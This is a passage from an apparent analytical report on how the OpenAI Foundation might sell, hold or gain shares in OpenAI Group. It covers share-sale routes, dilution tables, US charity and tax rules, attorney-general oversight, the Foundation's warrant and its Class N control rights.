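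The company could also buy shares from the Foundation. If it spent $25 billion on them at a $1.25 trillion valuation and cancelled them, the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 20.3%, compared with 19.9% if an outsider bought them. But the company would be spending cash that it is now struggling to raise.

The Foundation could also sell shares directly to a private investor. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that first backed OpenAI in 2022, is selling part of its stake, according to *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026). Private companies often reserve the right to block such sales or to buy the shares first. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has such rights over the Foundation's shares.

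Investor demand would probably limit a large sale more than the need for permission would. OpenAI cut the size and price of its current funding round because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A large sale now would compete with that fundraising, because investors who buy the Foundation's shares have less money to spend on new ones.

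### Selling in a public offering and afterward

An IPO would bring in far more buyers. The Foundation could add some of its shares to the offering, and the banks managing it would sell them at the same price as the company's new shares. Suppose the offering raised $100 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, with $75 billion from new shares and $25 billion from the Foundation's. The Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 18.6%, but it would have the cash for its whole commitment. If all the shares sold were new, its stake would fall to 20.2% and it would receive no cash.

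The banks would probably resist so large a sale by the controlling holder, since buyers might think it doubts the price. They also usually ask existing holders to promise not to sell their remaining shares for about six months, an agreement called a lock-up. If OpenAI listed in the first half of 2027, a standard lock-up would keep the Foundation from selling in the market until the second half of that year at the earliest.

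After the lock-up, ordinary market sales would fall under Rule 144 of the SEC, the federal stock market regulator. The rule lets holders resell shares that the company never registered for public sale. It sets stricter conditions for an "affiliate", meaning someone who controls the company or is under its control. In any three months, an affiliate may sell up to 1% of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. The affiliate must also notify the SEC of all but very small sales.

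The Foundation would be an affiliate because it appoints the directors, so the limit would still apply however few ordinary shares it had left. But the limit is high for a company this large. If OpenAI's ordinary shares form a single class worth $1.25 trillion, the Foundation could sell 1%, or $12.5 billion, every three months, for up to $50 billion a year. It could sell more through a registered offering, which the volume limit does not cover.

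The market's capacity to absorb the shares would be a tighter limit, at least in the early years. Suppose $100 billion of shares trade freely after the offering and 1% of them change hands each day. If the Foundation kept its sales to a tenth of the daily volume to avoid pushing the price down, it could sell $100 million a day. Selling $25 billion would then take about 250 trading days, or one year. Selling in large blocks would be faster, but buyers of blocks usually want a discount. A 5% discount on $25 billion would cost the Foundation $1.25 billion.

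Inside information could also delay sales. US law forbids trading on important facts about a company that the public does not know, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee might, for example, be considering whether to halt a major model release, a decision that could move the share price. The Foundation would have to wait until such facts were public before selling.

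Shareholders who often have inside information usually sell through a prearranged trading plan. The holder sets the dates and amounts while it has no inside information, waits at least 30 days, and then leaves the sales to a broker. Such a plan would let the Foundation keep selling steadily during a safety dispute at the company. The Foundation would still have a financial interest in the dispute, since halting a release might lower the price it received for its next batch of shares.

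### Borrowing against the shares or giving them away

The Foundation could borrow money against its shares, which would leave its percentage unchanged as long as it met the loan's terms. But at an assumed interest rate of 7%, a $25 billion loan would cost $1.75 billion a year in cash, more than the Foundation has planned to invest in its first full year of grantmaking. If lenders advanced 20% of the shares' value, the Foundation would also have to pledge $125 billion of stock, or 46% of its holding at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

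A loan would be most dangerous if the share price crashed, because lenders normally demand more security or early repayment when pledged shares lose value. The Foundation might then have to sell shares at a low price. A small loan is much safer. Borrowing $1 billion for a year at the same rate would cost $70 million and could fund the grants until an IPO.

The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities. This would lower its percentage as much as a sale would, and the recipient would have to find a buyer. A large university or another foundation could wait for the IPO, but a group such as PICO California, a community organizing network that received $450,000 in the December round, would find it hard to pay its staff with shares. OpenAI has also restricted gifts of its shares before. It let employees donate stock in 2021 and 2022, then promised another opportunity but put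 it on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. The company reopened donations only after the recapitalization.

Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI has not ruled out taking the proposed 5% government stake from the nonprofit's shares. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, those shares would be worth two and a half times the Foundation's $25 billion commitment, but giving them to the government would not fund any grants.

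### How far sales would lower the stake

The commitment looks affordable at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking. Selling $25 billion of shares would reduce the Foundation's stake by 2 percentage points, or about 9% of its $274 billion holding. At half that company valuation, the same sale would reduce the stake by 4 points. Selling $1 billion a year, roughly the pace so far, would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point a year at the higher valuation.

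The Foundation would have to sell much faster to change its position. A 5% annual rate is a useful benchmark because American law requires private foundations to pay out about that share of their assets each year, though the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and the requirement does not apply to it. Selling 5% of the remaining holding each year leaves 95% of the stake after one year and about 60% after ten:

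21.9% × 0.95¹⁰ = 13.1%

New shares issued by the company would reduce the percentage further. If each year's new shares make up 3% of all shares, the Foundation's stake after ten years is 21.9% × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰, or about 9.7%. The table gives the stake after ten years at other rates, starting from 21.92% and excluding the warrant and any one-time dilution from the IPO.

| Share of its holding sold each year | No new shares | New shares of 3% a year | New shares of 5% a year |
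|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| 2% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 4.6% |

An IPO that raised $100 billion from new shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lower every figure by a further 8%, so the 9.7% would become 8.9%.

The share price does not affect this table, because a Foundation that sells a fixed proportion of its holding loses the same percentage at any price. A higher price gives it more to spend. If the Foundation instead sets its budget in dollars, it has to sell fewer shares when the price is higher. The next table assumes that it sells $10 billion of shares at the start of each year for ten years and that the company issues no new shares.

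| Change in share price each year | Stake after ten years | Value of the remaining stake |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 8.5% | $37 billion |
| No change | 13.9% | $174 billion |
| Rises 10% | 16.5% | $535 billion |
| Rises 20% | 17.9% | $1,385 billion |

If the share price rises by 10% a year, the Foundation can give away $100 billion over the decade and still end up with almost twice its present wealth. If the price falls by 10% a year, the Foundation has to sell more than half its stake to fund the same grants, and its remaining shares are worth about a seventh of today's holding.

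### Selling early or holding

One argument for selling early is that the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in a single company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Eyes On OpenAI coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts. If OpenAI's valuation fell by 80% to $250 billion, the Foundation's 21.9% stake would be worth about $55 billion, and raising $25 billion would require selling almost half of its shares instead of 9%.

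The other argument is that the work is urgent. Not For Private Gain notes that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, and finds the slow pace surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, money for AI safety and biological defense will do the most good in the next few years. Davidmanheim wants the Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. He argues that if OpenAI transforms the world, the Foundation will be immensely rich after its grants have stopped mattering, and that if the company crashes, the Foundation may be unable to keep its promise at all.

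OpenAI's leaders have argued for holding the shares mostly because they expect them to grow in value. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake will be worth and the more it will pay for. OpenAI's rising valuation partly supports this. A holder who sold $1 billion of stock at August's $852 billion valuation gave up shares that would be worth about $1.47 billion if OpenAI completes its current round at the $1.25 trillion it is seeking. The cost of selling can be much greater over longer periods. At 20% growth a year, $10 billion of shares today would be worth $62 billion in ten years. But nobody can count on such growth, and the same leaders forecast that AGI is imminent, which makes it harder to justify waiting a decade.

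A shortage of good uses for the money is a stronger reason to go slowly. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* says that few organizations working on AI's effects could absorb $1 billion even over their whole lifetimes, and that founding and guiding new ones takes scarce talent. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the Foundation's disease program, oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants in his previous job, but $25 billion is fifty times $500 million. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, and by September it still had no chief executive.

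This is a reason to delay spending but not selling. The Foundation could sell shares now, put the proceeds into government bonds and make grants as its staff found good ones. It would give up any further gains on those shares, but a crash in OpenAI's share price could no longer prevent it from keeping its promise.

The remaining objection is that if the Foundation sells shares, investors may conclude that it knows something bad about OpenAI, and the resulting fall in price would hurt all shareholders, including the Foundation. Davidmanheim replies that if a sale could destroy the share price, the price was never sound, and that investors are less likely to worry if the Foundation is clearly spending the money. The first point is too strong, because a sudden large sale can temporarily lower the share price of a healthy company. The second is persuasive for gradual sales on a published schedule.

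Selling about 9% of the holding to secure the $25 billion therefore looks prudent if the Foundation can get a fair price, and it would keep the other 91% in case OpenAI keeps growing. The case for selling most of the holding depends much more on whether AGI is near and whether the Foundation can spend the money well. In either case, the best opportunity to sell will probably come during or after the IPO, when the company will want as few sellers as possible. Because the two boards overlap, the Foundation's directors have a further reason to wait.

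## Charity and tax rules on holding and selling the shares

American tax law gives the Foundation's directors more freedom to delay selling shares than the directors of most large grant makers have. The law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity typically gets its money from many sources or does a recognized kind of public work, such as running a hospital. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Private foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year and may own only a limited part of any business. Neither rule applies to an ordinary public charity.

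Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as one, though some commentators speculated after the recapitalization that it had become a private foundation. The New York Times report on the 2025 tax return, relayed by Slashdot, also describes the foundation as "not private" but does not give the legal basis. Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* in November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization. It includes a completed schedule for charities that rely on donations from the public, so OpenAI almost certainly claimed public charity status on that basis.

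### The public support test

To qualify as publicly supported, a charity must show that at least one third of its total support over five years came from the public. It can also qualify with 10% if other facts show that it is set up to attract public money. Total support consists mainly of gifts, grants, interest and dividends. A single donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, unless the donor is a government or another publicly supported charity. A charity that reaches one third in one year also keeps the status for the following year.

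For 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported $7.7 million of public support out of a total of $8.9 million, or 86.75%. Almost all of it arrived in 2020 and 2023. OpenAI reported no gifts above the 2% cap of about $177,000, so the money must have come from donors who each gave less than that, or from governments and other charities.

The Foundation's stock does not directly affect this percentage, because the test measures income and excludes gains from selling investments. A charity with $140 billion of shares can pass the test because of a few million dollars in old donations. But cash from the company to the Foundation can quickly change the result.

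The table extends the 2024 figures by two years. It assumes that the Foundation needed $27 million of new cash in 2025 and $400 million in 2026, earned $600,000 of interest each year, and received no other donations. It treats the recapitalization as an exchange, not a gift.

| Source of the new cash | Public support, 2021–2025 | Public support, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares or borrowing | 75% | 69% |
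| Donations from the company | 17% | 3% |
| Dividends from the company | 15% | 1% |

The Foundation keeps its status through 2025 in every case because of its 2024 result. In 2026, donations or dividends on this scale would take it below both thresholds. The Foundation could ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disregard a large donation as an "unusual grant", but that exclusion is for gifts from disinterested outsiders, and it would be hard to class the company as one.

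Selling shares is therefore safer for the Foundation's tax status than taking money from the company, but income from investing the proceeds could still threaten that status. If the Foundation sold $25 billion of shares and bought government bonds paying 4%, it would earn $1 billion a year in interest, all of which counts toward total support. It would eventually need about $500 million a year in public donations to keep public support at one third of the total, or $111 million to keep it at 10%. It received almost no donations in 2024, so it could lose its public charity status unless it spent the proceeds quickly or qualified on another basis. Buying shares in companies that pay little or no dividend would avoid most of this problem but carry more risk.

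### What a private foundation has to pay

If the Foundation became a private foundation, it would have to distribute roughly 5% of the average value of its investment assets each year. That would be $8.4 billion on the $167 billion it reported at the end of 2025. On an ordinary stake worth $274 billion, it would be $13.7 billion, about nine times the recent pace of grant approvals. Not For Private Gain criticizes that pace by comparing it with the 5% rule. The Foundation could meet the requirement by giving shares to charities it does not control, but this would reduce its percentage stake just as a sale would. If it distributed less than the minimum, it would owe a 30% tax on the shortfall.

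A private foundation also pays a 1.39% tax on its net investment income, including gains from selling shares. If nearly the entire sale price counted as gain, raising $25 billion would cost the Foundation about $350 million in tax.

The Foundation would also face a near-total ban on trading with its insiders, who include its directors and major donors. If the company had donated enough to count as a major donor, it could buy back the Foundation's shares only by offering the same terms to every holder of that class of shares.

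### The limit on business holdings

Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code would threaten the Foundation's control of the company. A private foundation and its insiders may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. The Foundation's ordinary stake of about 22% seems to put it just over that limit, and a little more dilution would seem to solve the problem.

Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. In one example, a class of stock elects three of a company's eight directors, and a foundation owns a fifth of that class. The class has 37.5% of the voting power, so the foundation has 7.5%. The OpenAI Foundation owns all of the Class N stock, which elects the whole board. By this measure it holds 100% of the voting stock, however small its ordinary stake becomes.

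The Foundation might still be able to keep every ordinary share. A private foundation may hold any amount of nonvoting stock if its insiders own no more than 20% of the voting stock, and the Foundation's insiders own none. Ordinary stockholders can vote to remove directors but cannot appoint them, so their shares are probably nonvoting under the election test. But the California Attorney General's memorandum seems to include one other class, Class B common stock, among the shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors". If the ordinary shares are nonvoting, section 4943 would let the Foundation keep them but require it to give up most of its control.

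A private foundation usually has five years to dispose of excess holdings that it did not buy, and the IRS can allow five more for unusually large or complex gifts. The statute counts those years from a change in holdings, so it is unclear how it would treat a charity whose tax status changed while its holdings stayed the same. Once any grace period ended, the Foundation would owe a tax of 10% of the value of the excess each year, and 200% if it still did not dispose of the excess. The Class N stock would be hard to value because it has no market price.

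Several exceptions exist, but most do not fit OpenAI:

- The limit rises to 35% if unrelated outsiders effectively control the company. At OpenAI, the Foundation has control.
- Congress created an exception in 2018 that suited Newman's Own, a food company owned by a charity. The foundation must own all the voting stock, the company must give all its operating profits to charity, and most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the company. OpenAI fails the last two conditions.
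- Investments made mainly for a charitable purpose do not count, provided that making money is not a significant purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Taylor's argument that growth in the stake will pay for the Foundation's work.
- A business that itself carries out the charity's purpose does not count either.

OpenAI's best argument would be that its business carries out the charity's purpose. The memorandum requires the company and the Foundation to have the same mission. In the 2024 return, OpenAI listed early work on the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini model among the nonprofit's accomplishments. The IRS would probably ask whether selling ChatGPT subscriptions itself advances the mission or mainly raises money. If OpenAI won that argument, the IRS would also exclude the stake from the assets it uses to calculate the 5% payout.

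The outcome is uncertain enough to give the Foundation a strong reason to protect its present status, because losing that status could mean losing the power to choose the board.

### The duty to diversify

State law gives the Foundation a reason to sell some of its shares. Nearly every state, including Delaware and California, has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. It requires those who manage a charity's investments to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They must also diversify, unless they reasonably determine that, because of "special circumstances," the fund serves its purposes better without diversification. When a charity receives property, its managers must decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it.

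The act lets directors consider an asset's special relationship to the charity's purposes. That easily justifies keeping the Class N stock, which the Foundation holds to govern the company and not as an investment. The case for keeping all the ordinary shares is weaker, because the Foundation's power to appoint the board does not depend on them. The directors can still argue that large blocks are hard to sell at a fair price before an IPO. Expecting the shares to rise is a poor reason by itself to keep them, since any investor with all their money in one stock could give the same reason.

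In *Matter of Janes* (1997), New York's highest court held a bank liable for keeping most of an estate's stock portfolio in Eastman Kodak while the shares lost much of their value. But holding so much of one stock is not automatically unlawful. The Lilly Endowment, one of the largest private foundations in the United States, has kept most of its wealth in shares of drug maker Eli Lilly for decades.

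Delaware courts usually defer to nonprofit directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. Because the two boards overlap, a judge might look more closely at a decision to hold the shares. The directors' best protection would be a written decision on how many shares to keep and for how long, made with advice from people who do not work for the company. Under the act, courts judge directors on what they knew at the time, so this record would help them even if the share price later collapsed.

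### Whether an attorney general can review a sale

Bonta's memorandum does not require the Foundation to notify him before it sells ordinary shares. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in Class N rights, or the relocation of either headquarters outside California. Not For Private Gain reports that the Delaware agreement lists the same events except the headquarters relocation. It reports no known action by September 2026 that would have triggered either notice requirement.

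Selling the Foundation's entire ordinary stake, or giving ordinary shares to the government, would normally fall outside this list because the Foundation would keep its Class N stock. Bonta can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require notice.

He would have to rely on his general powers instead. California's Supervision Act lets him investigate a charity's transactions, demand documents and go to court to protect its assets. The memorandum preserves those powers and makes members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee available to his office twice a year, when his staff could ask about planned sales. In Delaware, Jennings can sue the directors for breaching their duties. But neither official has a general right to approve a share sale in advance. They would have to learn of it and then persuade a court to stop or undo it.

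Laws that require disclosure of very large disposals would help only a little. California requires its own nonprofit corporations to notify the attorney general 20 days before they dispose of all or substantially all of their assets outside the usual course of their activities. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so this law may not cover it, and selling 9% of its holding would fall far short of the threshold. Charities must report on their federal tax return whether they disposed of more than 25% of their net assets, but they file it after the year has ended. Even if the Foundation supplied an entire 5% government stake, it would give up only about 23% of its ordinary shares.

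An attorney general can still go to court to stop a sale. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the Hershey Trust's plan to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The trustees wanted to diversify, but the sale would have given up control and put local jobs at risk. If the Foundation sold ordinary shares gradually at market prices, it would keep its power over the board, and an attorney general would have much less reason to object.

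A gift to the government would be easier to challenge. Not For Private Gain points out that if the shares came from the nonprofit, the company's other investors would avoid dilution. The Foundation would then be using charitable assets to benefit private stockholders. A sale to an insider below market value would be even easier to challenge, and federal law would also tax the insider at 25% of the discount, rising to 200% if the insider did not repay the discount.

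### Which rules matter now

No current rule requires the Foundation to sell by a certain date or to sell a certain amount. The main legal pressure to sell is the duty to diversify, which leaves the directors wide discretion. The much stricter federal rules would apply only if the Foundation lost its public charity status.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to diversify | Now | Favors selling, unless special circumstances justify keeping the shares |
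| Public support test | Now | Favors selling over company donations or dividends, but discourages holding the proceeds in bonds |
| Tax on bargains for insiders | Now | Discourages sales to insiders below fair value |
| Attorneys general's power to sue | Now | Restrains careless or unfair sales, and could also support a challenge to holding everything |
| 5% annual payout | After a change of status | Forces the Foundation to sell or give away shares much faster |
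| 1.39% tax on investment income | After a change of status | Makes each sale slightly more expensive |
| Ban on trading with insiders | After a change of status | Could limit buybacks by the company |
| 20% limit on voting stock | After a change of status | Could force the Foundation to give up most of its Class N votes |

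## The warrant that could bring the Foundation more shares

The warrant is the only known arrangement, apart from share buybacks by the company, that could raise the Foundation's percentage stake without the Foundation paying full price for shares. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives "significant additional equity". The further the price is above the set price at expiry, the more shares it receives. The warrant should expire in October 2040, 15 years after the recapitalization.

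OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about the timing. Not For Private Gain reads the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which might let the Foundation collect as soon as the price was high enough. Taylor wrote of additional ownership when the company reaches "a valuation milestone" and gave no date. But OpenAI's fullest explanation ties the number of shares to the price "at expiration", so the safer reading is that the price in 2040 counts. The Foundation would then get nothing if the price peaked in 2035 and later collapsed.

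OpenAI has also not disclosed several terms that largely determine what the warrant is worth:

- How many shares it covers. This is the most important gap.
- The exact set price, and whether it rises with inflation. With inflation at 2.5% a year, a tenfold rise over 15 years is only a sevenfold rise in real terms.
- How the parties would measure the share price, especially if the company were still private in 2040.
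- What happens if another company buys OpenAI Group before the warrant expires.
- Whether the set price falls when the company pays dividends, which tend to lower a share's price.
- Whether the Foundation may sell the warrant or give it up.

Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose the warrant's economics immediately, and the IPO may force it to do so. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's confidential filing was an S-1, the registration document for a public offering. OpenAI must publish the S-1 before it markets the shares, and US rules require a company listing for the first time to state how many shares its outstanding warrants cover.

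### How the payoff works

The holder of a simple warrant pays the set price in cash and gets a fixed number of shares. OpenAI says that the number of shares grows with the price, which suggests that the Foundation pays no cash and takes its profit in shares. Suppose the warrant covers N shares at a set price K, and the market price at expiry is P. The right to buy N shares for K each when they sell for P is worth N × (P − K). Dividing by P turns that profit into shares:

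shares received = N × (1 − K / P)

The company in the earlier invented example had 100 shares worth $10 each, and a charity owned 26 of them. Suppose the charity also has a warrant over 10 shares with a set price of $100, and the company issues no other shares.

| Share price at expiry | Shares the charity receives | Value of those shares | Charity's percentage afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | 2 | $250 | 27.5% |
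| $200 | 5 | $1,000 | 29.5% |
| $400 | 7.5 | $3,000 | 31.2% |

The charity receives nothing if the share price is $100 or less, and it doesn't receive all 10 shares at any price. The company issues new shares to the charity, which dilutes every other stockholder.

Paying in cash would hardly be practical for the real Foundation. If its warrant covered shares equal to 10% of those the company had in October 2025, buying them at ten times the October price would cost $500 billion.

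### Why the test is the share price

A company's valuation rises whenever it sells new shares, even if the share price doesn't. The invented company's share price, for example, stayed at $10 when it raised $300. If the warrant depended on the valuation, as Taylor's phrase implies, OpenAI could help trigger it just by raising money. According to OpenAI's explanation of the terms, however, the milestone is the share price.

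The target therefore requires a higher company valuation as OpenAI issues more shares. If the share price rose tenfold from October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion, OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion with the same number of shares, or $7.5 trillion with 50% more. If the Foundation's stake is now 21.9%, the shares issued since October 2025 have already raised the required valuation to about $5.9 trillion.

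OpenAI's valuation had risen 2.5 times by November 2026, but its share price had risen only about 2.1 times. The Foundation's holding rose from $130 billion to about $274 billion with no change in the number of shares. To reach the tenfold target, the price still has to rise another 4.7 times in just under 14 years, or about 12% a year. That is less extreme than "tenfold" suggests, though no company has yet kept up such growth for so long from a starting value above $1 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the $1.25 trillion valuation is accurate, and investors have been reluctant to pay it.

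### What the 2025 tax filing adds

According to the tax filing described by Slashdot, the $167 billion total that the Foundation held at the end of 2025 included about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. The value of those rights is the first clue to the warrant's size.

Those rights are almost certainly the warrant. The New York Times noted that they were not part of the 26% stake, and OpenAI says the same of the warrant. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes the assets as equity and warrants. Nothing suggests that the Foundation has any other right to receive shares.

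The $26.8 billion is much more likely to be the estimated value of the warrant itself than the 31 December market value of all the shares it covers. The filing lists the amount among the Foundation's assets, and including the full price of shares that the Foundation might never receive would greatly overstate its wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also treats the amount as part of what the Foundation's interests were worth.

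OpenAI does not appear to have published its valuation method. The $140.2 billion for the ordinary shares is 8% more than October's $130 billion and implies a company worth about $539 billion. No funding round used that valuation, so it probably came from an appraisal. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from the company's audited accounts that it lost $41.55 billion in 2025 on changes in the fair value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". Fair value is an estimated sale price, so OpenAI was estimating the value of at least one warrant that year. Zitron does not say who held it, and the loss cannot be split between the warrant and the convertible interests.

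The table estimates how many shares the warrant covers if its fair value is $26.8 billion. It uses the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing rights to buy shares, and assumes a set price of exactly ten times October's, expiry in October 2040, an interest rate of 4% and no dividends. The remaining input is volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings in a year. With high volatility, the share price can end up much further above the set price, so the right to buy each share is worth more and $26.8 billion corresponds to fewer shares.

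| Assumed volatility | Shares covered, as a percentage of the October 2025 total | Warrant's value at November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | $78 billion |
| 60% | 10% | $60 billion |
| 80% | 7% | $55 billion |

These calculations are rough, and an appraiser might well have used a different model or applied a discount because the warrant is hard to sell. If the $26.8 billion is instead the price of all the shares covered, the warrant covers only about 5% of the October total. Either way, the warrant was worth about as much as another 5% of the company at the end of 2025.

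That helps a little in judging whether the nonprofit got a fair price. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, the Midas Project had complained that the warrant was "of unspecified value". If the filing is right, the ordinary stake and the warrant together were worth about 31% of the company. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares. To bring the nonprofit even to half, the warrant would have to deliver shares equal to 48% of the October total, assuming the company issued no others. The largest estimate in the table is less than half of that 48%.

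### Whether the warrant makes up for dilution

Until the warrant pays out, it brings the Foundation no shares, so it does not stop the Foundation's percentage from falling. The Foundation also cannot count on it to pay for grants.

The next table shows how much of the Foundation's stake the warrant might restore in 2040. It uses the middle estimate, a warrant covering 10% of the October 2025 total, and starts with the Foundation at 21.9% in late 2026. The annual rates mean the same as in the earlier projections of new shares. The table includes no share sales by the Foundation and no separate allowance for a public offering.

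| New shares each year | Company's value when the share price reaches ten times October's | Stake in 2040 without the warrant | Stake in 2040 if the price reaches twenty times October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7.9 trillion | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| 5% | $12.2 trillion | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| 10% | $25.9 trillion | 5.0% | 5.9% |

Even after a twentyfold rise in the share price, the warrant would add less than 3 percentage points to the Foundation's stake. In the 2% case, the Foundation would need new shares equal to about 20% of the October 2025 total to return to 26%. Only the largest estimate of the warrant includes that many shares, and the Foundation would receive them only if the share price reached at least 70 times its October 2025 level.

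The warrant could still be worth a lot in dollars. At twenty times the October price, it would deliver shares worth $500 billion. But the Foundation's ordinary shares would then be worth $2.6 trillion, so it would get the extra money when it needed it least. The warrant pays nothing if OpenAI does only moderately well.

OpenAI says that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft started with roughly 27% and the Foundation with 26%, so if both kept all their shares and neither bought more, the Foundation would need only a little over 1% of the October total to overtake Microsoft. A warrant covering 10% would provide that many shares once the price was about 11% above the set price. But the Foundation plans to sell shares to pay for grants, and those sales could easily cancel the gain.

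A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post guessed that the board designed the warrant to replace the old profit caps. Microsoft's stake at the recapitalization was worth nearly ten times what it had invested, so another tenfold rise would bring it to about 100 times, the level of the original cap. This is a plausible explanation of the trigger, but the nonprofit would receive far less than under the caps, which would have given it every dollar above them. With its 26% stake and a warrant covering 10%, it would receive about 33 cents of each dollar above the set price, and less once other new shares diluted its stake.

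Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI will honor the warrant, given what the nonprofit has already lost. OpenAI seems unlikely to refuse outright, because the warrant is a contract and the attorneys general could sue if the Foundation's directors failed to enforce it. The directors seem more likely to agree to weaken it, for example to make the company more attractive to new investors. Such a change is not among the events that require advance notice to California's attorney general.

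### Speed, caution and risk

Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better. It warns in particular that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions on whether the company may release a model. OpenAI presents the link to the share price as an advantage because it ties the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates over the long term.

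OpenAI's answer is fairly convincing for decisions made now. Delaying a model by three months in 2027 would probably have little effect on the share price in 2040, while a disaster caused by that model could ruin the company. A holder who cares only about the 2040 price should want to avoid one. But the share price reflects only the harm the company expects to pay for. If a release mostly endangered other people, and courts were unlikely to hold OpenAI responsible, the warrant would give the Foundation no financial reason to stop it.

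The warrant also makes risk-taking more attractive to the charity. Suppose the invented company's share price is certain to be $100 at expiry. The charity's warrant over 10 shares then pays nothing. Now suppose the company can take a risk that makes the price either $50 or $150, with equal chances. The average price is still $100, so the charity's 26 ordinary shares are worth the same on average. But the warrant pays $500 if the price rises and still pays nothing if it falls, so its average payout increases from zero to $250.

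This incentive would be strongest in the late 2030s if the share price were then close to the set price. A delay of a few months could decide whether the Foundation received any shares, and the committee would have to ignore that when judging the model's safety.

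## The Class N stock that gives the Foundation control

The Foundation's right to choose the company's directors comes with its Class N stock, so it keeps that right even if it never receives any shares under the warrant. A Delaware company sets out the rights of each class of stock in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Those rights bind everyone who later buys its shares.

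OpenAI Group's certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to Donovan in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one share beyond the round number is consistent with Aguilar and Bracy's description of a single Class N share. If there is only one, the Foundation cannot sell part of its control and keep the rest.

This account of the certificate's terms comes from two other documents. The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes several clauses, and Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement summarizes others and cites them by article. The memorandum leaves some details of the approval rights to "definitive documents", so the certificate may attach conditions to those rights that are in neither document.

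### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft and the other outside investors have no say. The company's own board presumably has none either, because a sole power to appoint would override Delaware's default rules, which often let the remaining directors fill an empty seat. The company's directors, including Altman, can still take part in the choice as directors of the Foundation.

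The Foundation's board can also remove the company's directors with only a vote of its own members, whereas other stockholders would have to organize a stockholder vote. Not For Private Gain calls the removal power "non-exclusive" because stockholders can also remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot choose the replacements.

Neither power depends on how much ordinary stock the Foundation owns. If the company doubled its share count by issuing new shares to others, the Foundation's ordinary stake would fall from about 22% to 11%, but the Foundation would still appoint every director.

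The directors give the Foundation indirect influence over almost everything else the company does, because they hire the chief executive, approve large contracts and decide when to issue shares. But the Foundation cannot give them orders. If they rejected its view of a contract, it could only persuade or replace them.

### Six actions that need written approval

The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do any of the following:

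1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend Article III of the certificate, which states the mission.
3. Sell the company or its material assets.
4. Issue more Class N shares.
5. Create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, apart from certain Class B shares.
6. Change the certificate or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder's rights.

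The veto over Article III protects both the statement of purpose and the rule that directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain cites the article's second paragraph as the source of this rule, which the company therefore cannot drop without the Foundation's consent.

The limits on new voting stock keep the Foundation's control from being diluted as its ordinary stake has been. Without them, the company could issue 99 Class N shares to a friendly investor and leave the Foundation with 1% of the votes for directors. It could also create special shares for its founders. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when that company listed in November. OpenAI would need the Foundation's agreement to give Altman shares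 that helped elect directors.

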